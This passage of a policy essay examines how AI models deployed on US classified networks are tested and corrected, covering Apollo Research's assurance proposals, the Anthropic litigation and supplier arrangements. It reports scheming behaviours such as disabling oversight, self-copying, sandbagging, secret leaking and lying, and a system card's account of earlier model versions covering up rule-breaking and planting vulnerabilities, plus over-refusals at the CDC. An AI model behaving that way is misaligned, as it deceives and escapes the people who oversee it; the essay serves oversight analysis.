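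They also fit badly with the strategy's promise of fast learning. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon revise its weapons testing policies to require repeated testing and continuing input from users, which is much the same process Hegseth wants for AI. The department fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five more. Someone has to collect and compare what users report, and this office now has far fewer people to do it.

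### Apollo Research's proposals

The Trump administration, in its 2025 AI Action Plan, told the Pentagon and other agencies to refine their guidance on responsible AI and to publish a standard for AI assurance in the intelligence agencies. In October 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposed what the new guidance should contain in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025). The proposal starts from two principles the Pentagon had already adopted. A model is reliable if it dependably does what its designers intended and avoids undesirable behaviour. It is governable if the agency using it can disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways.

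They concede that no test can positively show that a model is reliable. Testers can only look for signs that it isn't, as in a background check on a job applicant. The sign they care most about is scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developer or users did not intend while hiding those goals or its true abilities. They want agencies to test for at least eight kinds of behaviour:

- disabling the mechanisms that oversee it
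- copying itself to another server
- deliberately doing badly in tests
- sabotaging a task or system
- secretly reporting information to outsiders
- gaming the measure by which people judge it
- gaining access to restricted tools
- lying

Secret reporting poses a particular risk on a classified network, because a model that objected to its user's conduct might send classified data to the press or to employees of the developer who lack a security clearance. If a model deliberately did badly on tests, an agency would be approving it based on false results. Models have shown several of these behaviours in controlled simulations, but Pistillo and Stix do not claim that the models of 2025 posed an imminent danger.

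To test governability, they would have people attack the agency's own controls, assuming that the model is trying to evade them. If the model could get past a monitor or resist shutdown, the agency should find out before relying on either safeguard.

Their timetable is close to the process Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Agencies would begin in a controlled setting, then move to realistic but low-stakes work with unclassified information, and only gradually to anything more serious. If a model did something worrying in the field, they would return it to the controlled setting for study. Agencies would also write down in advance what results they expect. This would partly answer Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that nobody has settled how many failures are too many, since an agency would have committed to a limit before seeing the scores.

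Apollo is recommending the kind of test it specialises in, and concern about scheming should not draw attention away from more ordinary problems. An honest model that confuses two speakers would pass all eight tests. The gradual timetable and preset limits would also help with ordinary errors.

Three months later, Hegseth's strategy ordered a new benchmark for buying models, but one that measured "model objectivity", by which Hegseth meant freedom from ideological tuning. He also ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. The public text doesn't require testing for scheming or starting with low-stakes work, though the strategy also has classified annexes.

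Pistillo and Stix suggested a way to require the tests without new guidance. The Pentagon's 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI used a flexible type of prototype contract, in which the two sides can negotiate almost any terms. The department could write the tests into such a contract and refuse to move to full production until the model passes.

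## The case that public use of similar models provides the feedback

Testers who try 1,000 prompts will usually miss a mistake that a model makes once in 10,000 uses. The public tries vastly more prompts, using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for letters, computer code, homework and legal research, and many people complain when the answers are bad. If the model on a secret network is nearly the same as the public version, the public has already done much of the testing without putting a military operation at risk.

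Nobody seems to have defended this argument in full, so this is a reconstruction. A government version inherits most of its faults from a public model. The public model has so many users that someone finds and reports nearly every fault. The developer then fixes the fault, and the fix reaches the government version before or soon after its release. On this view, secrecy does little harm because the developer learns about the same failures from other customers.

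Anthropic came fairly close to making this argument in June 2025, when it said its Claude Gov models had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. But that statement was about tests before release, not what millions of users discover later.

### How many sessions it takes to find a fault

Some simple arithmetic shows when the argument works. Suppose a model fails in a particular way in a fraction *p* of sessions, and users report a fraction *r* of those failures. The chance that any one session leads to a report is *pr*. The chance that *n* sessions all pass without a report is (1 − *pr*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one report is:

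1 − (1 − *pr*)^*n*

As a hypothetical example, suppose a fault appears once in 10 million sessions, in both public and classified use, and users report 1% of failures. The chance that somebody reports the fault is then 63% across a billion public sessions and 0.1% across a million classified sessions.

If only classified material triggers a fault, and it occurs in 1 of every 10,000 classified sessions, the public will never find the fault, however many people use the model.

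| Fault | Where people use the model | Sessions | Expected failures | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both versions | In public | 1 billion | 100 | 63% |
| Shared by both versions | On classified networks | 1 million | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Triggered only by classified material | In public | 1 billion | 0 | 0% |
| Triggered only by classified material | On classified networks | 1 million | 100 | 63% |

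Public use is far better at finding the shared fault, but classified users would probably never encounter it in a million sessions. The fault that only classified material triggers would affect them about 100 times, and there is a 37% chance that nobody would report any of those failures.

Most real faults lie between these extremes. With a thousand times as many sessions, the public will meet more failures of a given kind unless the fault is over a thousand times as common per session in classified work. Confusing the speakers in a long transcript is probably well below that ratio, since people often ask chatbots to summarise meetings and interviews, but misreading the code words one armed group uses for its commanders may well be above it.

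The formula also overstates the benefit of public use, because one complaint rarely leads to a correction. If the developer investigates only after three similar reports, the chance that public use leads to an investigation of the shared fault falls from 63% to 8%. The reporting rate will also vary by fault, and may be close to zero for mistakes that users don't notice.

### How government versions differ from public ones

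The argument therefore depends on how much the government versions and their uses differ from the public ones. They differ least on GenAI.mil. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* describes ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government as custom variants, but the Pentagon expects its staff to use ChatGPT Mil much as anyone else uses ChatGPT, for routine tasks and long documents. Its examples for Grok are market research for purchasing staff and supply-chain management for logisticians. Companies use the public versions for similar work, so if ChatGPT misreads tables in long reports, a company's accountants will probably notice before the Navy's do.

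Claude Gov differs more from the public Claude models. Besides making the models refuse less often, Anthropic improved their handling of intelligence and defence documents, cybersecurity data, and languages and dialects important to national security. These changes probably made the models better at government work. But if a change also introduced a fault, such as overconfidence in translating a rare dialect, public users could not find it.

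Even the difference in refusals means that public use provides less evidence, because when the public version declines a question, nobody learns whether its answer would have been right. The difference is large enough to matter in ordinary agency work, as the CDC's refused prompts showed.

It is less certain that anyone has trained a model on the Pentagon's own data. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) says such data was "reportedly used" in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on specialised examples. The paper cites Anthropic's announcement of its July 2025 agreement with the department, but Anthropic only described plans there for "working prototypes fine-tuned on DOD data", which doesn't show that analysts ever received one.

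Other companies have made specialised versions of public models. Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 for national security work such as planning military operations and analysing an adversary's vulnerabilities, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Anyone can download the ordinary Llama 3 and study its faults, so Scale AI's version, Defense Llama, started with a good public record of them. That record is less useful for judging its military plans, since few members of the public ask for such plans and fewer could judge their quality.

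Public feedback can also lead to a fix that doesn't reach the government version. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov has only limited monitoring that cannot intervene. Suppose public users discover that a certain phrasing makes Claude produce dangerous instructions. Anthropic could retrain the model, but it might act faster by adding a filter that blocks the exchange. The public would stop seeing the failure, but the underlying model would still have the fault, and so would a government version without the filter.

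Anthropic also allows government users some uses that its commercial rules restrict. As of January 2026, its usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. Some members of the public no doubt break the commercial rules, but they are unlikely to report the model's mistakes when they do.

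The same mistake can also do more damage inside an agency, because the model has access to more. Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, argue that agencies should treat a model on a classified network as they would a cleared employee, who can cause harm deliberately or by accident. A model that attaches the wrong file to an email may embarrass a home user, but in an agency it could disclose secrets.

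They concede that misbehaviour in experiments doesn't show that models will behave the same way in real use. But their first recommendation is to test each model adversarially in the setting where the agency will use it. If they are right, an agency can't rely on a model's good record in public use alone, even when the public and government versions are identical.

Government users may also wait longer for fixes. The Pentagon tests each replacement model before approving it, so a fault that the developer has already fixed for the public can remain on a classified network for months. The wait for ChatGPT's first launch on GenAI.mil was more than six months, but later updates may be faster.

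One advantage of the wait is that the public has longer to find a model's faults before the government starts using it. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that the public's billion sessions take a month. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, there would be a 63% chance that someone had reported the shared fault before government users received the model. With a six-month wait, the chance would be over 99%. The department would benefit only if somebody collected those reports and checked them before approving the model, and the target leaves less time for that.

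### Claude Mythos Preview

The argument is hardest to defend for a model that government agencies can use and the public cannot. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the general public. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help defenders repair important software before attackers get similar tools.

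Twelve days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was using the model even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. One source said use was spreading within the department. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

Later evidence makes the basic claim hard to doubt. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in June that, according to the NSA's director, Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of internal network security. Even in the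 official's account, the agency's testers were using Mythos. In its August ruling the District Court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had given government partners access, though it relied on news reports for the NSA.

The agency's other uses of the model are less clear. Axios noted in April that other organisations were mostly searching their own systems for weaknesses. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that the NSA was also using Mythos for attacks, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. If this is true, those engineers may have seen failures at first hand, and a few good descriptions from them could be more useful to Anthropic than thousands of complaints from the public. But the NSA would also have been using the model outside Anthropic's published purpose, which was defensive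 cybersecurity only.

Many organisations besides the NSA had access to the model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

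Access within the American government was uneven. On 21 April, an Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was trying out the model while CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, had no access. CISA got the model in June but still lacked clear White House guidance on using it, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

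The White House also rejected a plan to add about 70 companies, partly because of security concerns and partly because officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. In early June, after further work with the government, Anthropic announced it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

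Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. The partners shared information and worked with third parties to sort through the model's findings. This was useful feedback on a task close to the NSA's own testing. It was also unusually reliable, because an engineer can often check whether a flaw is real by trying to exploit it, while an analyst can't check as easily who said what in an intercepted message.

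Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the model's abilities and safety in more than 240 pages. It was the first such report the company had published for a model it was keeping from general release. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It explained that people give a more capable model harder work and watch it less closely, so its rare failures do more damage.

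Some of those failures involved deception, with earlier versions occasionally breaking a rule and then hiding it. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and none involved the final version. But Anthropic warned that the rate "may be higher on other deployment distributions", meaning in other kinds of use.

When people asked earlier versions of the model to find vulnerabilities in software, it sometimes inserted one and then claimed it had been there all along. This happened only in isolated test environments, and Anthropic saw no clear case in the final version. Clearly dishonest acts of all kinds made up less than 1 in 500,000 of the model's responses. But that is an average over all the internal use Anthropic monitored, and Anthropic says its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data. This failure could happen only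 during a search for vulnerabilities. If such searches accounted for 1 response in 100 (an illustrative figure), the rate within them could have been as high as 1 in 5,000. An agency that used the model mainly to look for vulnerabilities would have faced that higher rate.

Anthropic learned of the worst behaviour through large-scale use combined with monitoring. Its 24-hour review before internal release missed the most concerning behaviours, and it found a few dozen significant incidents only after its staff began using the model widely. Small trials with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents, even though some partners had earlier, worse-behaved versions. The partners probably ran too few sessions or monitored them less closely than Anthropic did. This supports the claim that heavy use uncovers faults, but the users didn't have to be members of the public.

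In the same report, Anthropic advised partners not to use Mythos Preview where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. So although the public could not use the model, anyone could read about its known faults, and an agency could plan around them.

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general release, but the public got a comparable model about two months later. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Selected partners, including an intelligence agency, had used this class of model before the public did, which reversed the usual order of testing.

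Filters on Fable 5 check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. When they flag one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. Public use can therefore reveal a great deal about how Mythos 5 handles contracts, spreadsheets or long transcripts.

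Public sessions with Fable 5 provide very little feedback on hacking. In Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts to evade the filters, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 isn't capable enough to complete the high-risk requests it receives, so when a public user gets a poor answer to one, the fault is usually in Opus 4.8 or the filters. A billion public sessions may include almost none that test the abilities the NSA is most interested in.

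Public access was also soon interrupted when the US government imposed export controls on both models in mid-June and Anthropic suspended access to them. Some NSA analysts lost Mythos 5 as a result, though Defense One reported that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. If it did, it would have had a model of this class while the public had none. Fortune (2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 returned at the beginning of July.

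Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again the same underlying model, and that only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2. Security teams can now apply for advanced cyber abilities on several Claude models. These users are far fewer than the general public, but they are probably better at recognising when the model reports a false vulnerability. Anthropic also keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which gives it some chance of finding failures that nobody reports. It has no such record of what the Pentagon's users type into Claude Gov.

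## Who can see a failure on a classified network

Anthropic cannot read what the Pentagon's users type into Claude Gov, so it learns of a mistake there only if somebody tells it. Other developers may learn of more mistakes. OpenAI, for example, has announced that its own security-cleared staff will help the military use its models. If those staff can see the models' mistakes, OpenAI would know much more about them than the public does.

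Companies and agencies rarely explain who can read what on a classified system. The lawsuits over Anthropic's blacklisting are an exception, because each side had to describe the arrangement to a judge and its opponent had reason to challenge the description.

### What Anthropic can see of Claude Gov

In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic has no access that would let it disable Claude or change its behaviour. The Pentagon had originally argued that the company had too much access. In a four-page memo that March, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could do either "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", but the government later backed away from the claim. Such access would require some connection to the running model, which might also show Anthropic what the model was getting wrong.

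The technical details come mainly from the same unrebutted Anthropic declaration that described the department's tests. The Pentagon also had access to an audit of the Anthropic technology it was already using, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

When Anthropic delivers a model to a contractor such as Palantir instead of to the department, the contractor stands between the analyst and the developer. The contractor may know a lot about how Claude performs in its software, but the court made no finding about what contractors see or pass on.

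Claude Gov's limited monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores. The court did not say who does. Even with full access to the scores, Anthropic would learn little about ordinary mistakes. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of reports on a militia, and the summary cites a report that doesn't exist. The monitor would probably give the prompt a low score because the request itself is harmless.

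A running Claude model does not change, though Michael also warned in the memo that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced". Someone investigating a failure can therefore give the same reports to the same model months later and see whether it invents a source again.

A person can still tell Anthropic about a mistake. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so that it could support classified projects. Its cleared employees could presumably read a classified description of a failure, but only if an agency chose to send one.

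### Why Anthropic heard only praise

There are two ways to read Anthropic's statement that government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

One possibility is that Claude worked well. Agencies had little reason to hide problems from the company that could fix them, and Hegseth himself praised the model days before the blacklisting. If analysts had been finding invented sources every week, somebody would probably have complained to Anthropic.

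The other possibility is that analysts did find errors, but no one outside heard about them. An official can tell a supplier that the analysts like the product without revealing anything secret, but a useful complaint has to describe what the analyst asked and what the model got wrong, and both may be classified. Analysts who spot an invented source can delete it in seconds, whereas reporting it to an outside company might require a security review. So a developer could hear mostly praise even from customers who see many mistakes.

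Anthropic's statement can't be a complete record of what customers told it, because its own evidence included the CDC's refused prompts, which were not positive feedback. Anthropic probably meant its customers' overall opinions of Claude. The second reading is much more likely for minor errors, but for serious ones the statement isn't enough to tell which reading is right.

The CDC case is useful because little prevented staff from reporting the problem. They could presumably tell Anthropic exactly what they had asked, and Anthropic could then try the same prompt on the same commercial model. The repair took some time, since an email from the company's negotiations with the Pentagon that winter describes the problem as "now almost resolved", but the court saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with it.

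The repair may also have been easy, and it was easier than teaching a model to stop inventing sources. Anthropic had to let the agency do work that the commercial version blocked, and the court did not say whether this required retraining.

### The appeals court's fear of the next version

The judges ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, but they did not find that the company could interfere with a running model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. Anthropic had said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

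Katsas had raised the same point at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* quotes him as saying that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". The California judge, Rita Lin, had asked what Anthropic could do to the Claude already on the network, while Katsas and Rao were more concerned with the Claude that would replace it.

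The two courts also applied different laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system, and Lin found no basis for suspecting Anthropic of that. The 2018 law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas and Rao accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In their view, the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

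The government's lawyers had raised a related fear in California, that Anthropic could alter a model "preemptively and surreptitiously" before delivery to reflect the company's moral views. Lin replied that the department tests each new model and decides when to install it. But tests can miss a change that only a rare trigger activates.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reports that she concluded "manipulate" means deliberate, deceptive subversion, because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage". A supplier that openly enforces limits on its product would not meet that definition. Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

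The ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points instead of Congress's account of the threats it had in mind. The D.C. Circuit case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take it, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

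### Does fear of the developer discourage feedback?

The majority treated Anthropic's power to shape new versions of Claude as a source of risk, but the company needs the same power to correct faults. The law covers only changes that might deny the product's function, and some useful corrections look like such changes. Suppose Anthropic learned that Claude invents sources, and trained the next version to say more often that it can't find one. Some analysts would welcome the honesty, but others would see a model that no longer answers questions it used to answer. If motive doesn't matter, a cautious supplier might leave the fault uncorrected.

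The department also held it against Anthropic that the company's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, according to Michael's memo. Anthropic gave the appeals court media reports saying that it had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use.

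The California record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or worried about the operation's legality or ethics. The difference matters because a developer that can't see prompts has to ask how its model performed, which is a normal part of fixing a product. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working, and other suppliers could reasonably conclude that they should ask less.

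Claude's refusals at the CDC became part of the case against Anthropic, although the company had worked to fix them. The government's lawyers raised them repeatedly in California, and the appeals court majority in Washington also mentioned tasks that Claude's restrictions had blocked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The department can fairly reply that it did not punish anyone for reporting an error. The majority found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. A commander does need to know that a tool will still work next month, and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology "can create an operational risk even without an intent to sabotage" (America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds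 to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

The department could also give a developer information without giving it control. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Answering such calls would give a supplier some say over an operation. The department could refuse that arrangement and still send the supplier a list of sources its model had invented in the past month, which would give it no such say.

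There is little direct evidence of a chilling effect. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. Both warnings come from people with a stake in the outcome, and they are mostly about public debate and contracts. Lin held that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking "probing questions", but she was interpreting the narrower law.

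The dispute probably makes developers more reluctant to ask about failures. Its effect on whether agencies report them is less clear. An agency that distrusts its supplier may not want to reveal which prompts break the model, but the dispute gives agencies that trust their supplier no reason to withhold this.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

The department does seem willing to give a supplier it trusts a larger role. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and updated on 2 March, describes much closer involvement than Anthropic had:

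- The models run only in the cloud, and not on devices such as drones.
- OpenAI runs its own safeguards, including classifiers (programs that flag or block certain uses), and can update them.
- Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the models.
- Cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop" and help improve the systems over time.

The department lets OpenAI update the safeguards on a live system, which seems inconsistent with its case against Anthropic if its main worry was a developer's influence over a model in use. OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" as the basic rule, and Anthropic had not. This difference suggests that the department objected less to developers' involvement than to a supplier that might use that involvement to refuse the department.

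So far, though, OpenAI has only said that it will have this access. The contract language it published covers how the department may use the models, while the safeguards and cleared staff appear in OpenAI's own description of the deal, mostly in the future tense. OpenAI says the arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, such as the one against using the models for mass domestic surveillance. To do that, someone at the company would need to see prompts from a classified system, or at least the classifiers' results, and OpenAI did not explain who would see them or where.

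Amodei reportedly told his employees that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". His criticism should be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI was a rival that had just taken over his company's work. He also seems to have been talking about misuse, which is a separate problem from noticing mistakes. The safeguards could be poor at preventing surveillance even if the engineers working alongside them were good at noticing mistakes, or the other way round.

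Military users have tried newer versions of ChatGPT in Maven, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's staff saw how the model performed. To show that staff had access, OpenAI or the department would have to describe at least one case in which a cleared employee saw a failure and the company then corrected it. They could do this without revealing the prompt.

The February terms also did not cover the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which OpenAI said would need a new agreement to use its services. The Pentagon announced further deals for classified networks in May, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's earlier terms carried over.

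Google's terms are known only through press reports. CGTN (2026), relaying an article in The Information, reported that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks and has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts these terms with OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safeguards. A source confirmed to Axios that the deal allows "all lawful use", but the more detailed terms come from The Information's reporting. According to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, Google has never confirmed the specific terms of its Pentagon work.

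If the reports are right, Google has given up control, but not necessarily information. A company without a veto can still read error reports. Google would also learn from requests to loosen a filter what the filter had been blocking, much as the developer in the CDC case heard about refusals. It would not learn from those requests when Gemini had given a confident but wrong answer.

Even less is public about xAI. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI agreed to terms similar to Google's, which allow the military to use its models for "any lawful purpose". That permission doesn't establish what xAI can learn about Grok's mistakes when the Pentagon uses it.

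### One invented source, from the analyst to a new model

Suppose an analyst at a military command asks a model to summarise 30 secret reports on a militia's weapons. The summary says that the militia has bought anti-aircraft missiles, and it cites a report number that doesn't exist. Several people have to act before a later model makes this mistake less often:

1. The analyst looks up the number and finds no such report.
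2. The analyst tells whoever is responsible for the model at the command.
3. Somebody tells the developer.
4. The developer reproduces the mistake and finds out what causes it.
5. The developer trains a new model and checks that it invents fewer sources.
6. The department tests the new model and installs it.

No contract with a developer can make the analyst check the number in the summary. An analyst who trusts the summary won't notice the error or report it. Even an analyst who notices it may just delete the false sentence, since that solves the immediate problem. The suppliers' arrangements make the most difference once the analyst has reported the error.

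| | Claude Gov | OpenAI, if the terms work as described | Google and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can tell the developer | The department or a contractor | The department, or a cleared OpenAI engineer | The department; any other route is unclear |
| Whether the developer's staff can read the exchange | Only if someone sends it to cleared staff | Cleared staff may be able to | Unclear |
| What the developer can change without a new model | Nothing on the running system | Its classifiers | Google: filters, if the government asks. xAI: unclear |
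| What corrects the fault in the model | A new model | A new model | A new model |

A report of a failure in Claude Gov has to pass through the department and perhaps a contractor to reach Anthropic. Either may decide that one invented source isn't worth the paperwork. If the department does write to Anthropic, it may remove the classified details and send only a sentence such as "Claude sometimes makes up report numbers".

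Anthropic would then have to build its own test, perhaps from fictional reports about a fictional militia. This might work well, because language models commonly invent citations and the company could probably produce similar mistakes without secret material. But the fault might depend on something peculiar to the original reports, such as how one agency numbers them. In that case Claude might pass Anthropic's test, and the investigation would end with the fault still there.

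OpenAI's cleared engineers could avoid much of this. An engineer at the command could look at the summary with the analyst, run the same request several times and find that the model invents a number whenever a report is missing its first page. Nobody would have to write a formal complaint. But a few engineers can't watch every analyst, so they would mostly learn of mistakes that somebody brought to them.

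The engineer would also have to write an unclassified description of the failure, as the department would for Anthropic. Many of the people who train OpenAI's next model presumably have no clearance, and the company could not put secret reports into the training data for a public product. The engineer's description would be much better than the department's, because the engineer would have seen the failure and would know which details mattered. If those details were secret, the finding could still fail to reach the people who train the model.

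OpenAI could update its classifiers sooner than it could train a model, but this probably wouldn't help the analyst much. The classifiers described in its announcement check for forbidden uses, and summarising reports on a militia is an ordinary request.

The reported terms for Google and xAI don't prevent the department from sending an account of the mistake, but they don't make it anyone's job to collect one. If Google were asked to adjust its filters, Gemini might refuse fewer prompts, but it would still invent sources.

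If the same mistake had happened in the CDC's unclassified work, a staff member could have emailed the whole exchange to Anthropic, which could have run the prompt that afternoon. Secrecy would not have prevented the report, though a busy employee might still not have bothered to send it.

Under every arrangement, the analyst would keep using the faulty model while the department tested its replacement. Replacing the model would not correct the old summaries. If the claim about missiles had already reached a briefing, somebody would have to trace and withdraw it.

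Other analysts may have received invented sources in the meantime. A developer that keeps records of use, as Anthropic does with Mythos but not with Claude Gov, can search them for similar cases. The department could search its own records if it kept the exchanges and the offices using the model were allowed to compare them.

The department could catch this mistake without help from a developer. A simple program could compare each report number in a summary with the agency's index and flag any that don't exist. It would miss a summary that cites a real report for a claim that isn't in the report.

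## Which failures users would not notice

Few failures are as easy to check automatically as an invented report number, so correction usually has to start with a user who notices something wrong. How likely that is depends on the kind of failure:

- Obvious failures, such as refusals and crashes, leave the user without a usable answer.
- Plausible errors look like good answers. To notice one, the user has to compare the answer with something else, such as the original reports.
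- Concealed failures are ones that the model itself hides, for example by taking a step nobody authorised and leaving it out of its account of the work. To notice one, somebody has to examine records that the model did not write.

Users notice nearly all obvious failures, as CDC staff did when Claude refused their prompts. The main exception is work a model does unattended. If an agent summarises 1,000 files overnight and fails to open 12 of them, an analyst who would have noticed the failure on screen may see only a plausible summary in the morning.

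### Why analysts may not know the right answer

Some plausible errors take a minute to check, while others are almost impossible to check. Suppose a model reads 30 reports on a militia and makes three claims:

1. One of the reports mentions anti-aircraft missiles.
2. The militia has anti-aircraft missiles.
3. The militia will attack an airfield within a week.

The analyst can check the claim about the report by opening it. The analyst will find it harder to establish whether the militia has the missiles, because the report's source may have lied or guessed, and the army may learn the truth only if it captures a missile or the militia fires one. The analyst may never learn whether the prediction was right. If a commander doubles the guard in response to the warning and no attack follows, either the warning was wrong or the extra guards deterred the militia.

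Users of a targeting model also see the results of only some of its judgements, and those are unrepresentative of the rest. Suppose a model ranks 50 buildings by how likely each is to contain a command post, and a commander strikes the top five. Investigators may later discover that one of them was a family's home, although they might have to work from rubble in enemy territory. But if the model wrongly ranked a real command post 30th, nobody strikes it and probably nobody learns of the error.

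Sullivan argues that ground truth, the correct answer used to check an output, is incomplete in most military operations. He adds that people face institutional and political pressure to report success, so they have a reason to record a decision as correct when they are unsure. If an agency later tested a model against those records, it would partly be testing whether the model repeats the agency's mistakes.

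Having to work without ground truth isn't unique to AI, since human analysts have always had to do it. When a model only summarises documents, users can check its summary against them, but busy users may not.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence of it in a military population. They tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public who had taken an identical survey in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

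Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using a guide to its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was sometimes wrong. Kahn and colleagues scored only the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

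Across all scored rounds, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after statistical adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

This is fairly encouraging for the military, but it's unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public, when guessing would have scored 50%. People who know the answer can more easily ignore bad advice, although practice scores did not predict who followed bad advice in this experiment.

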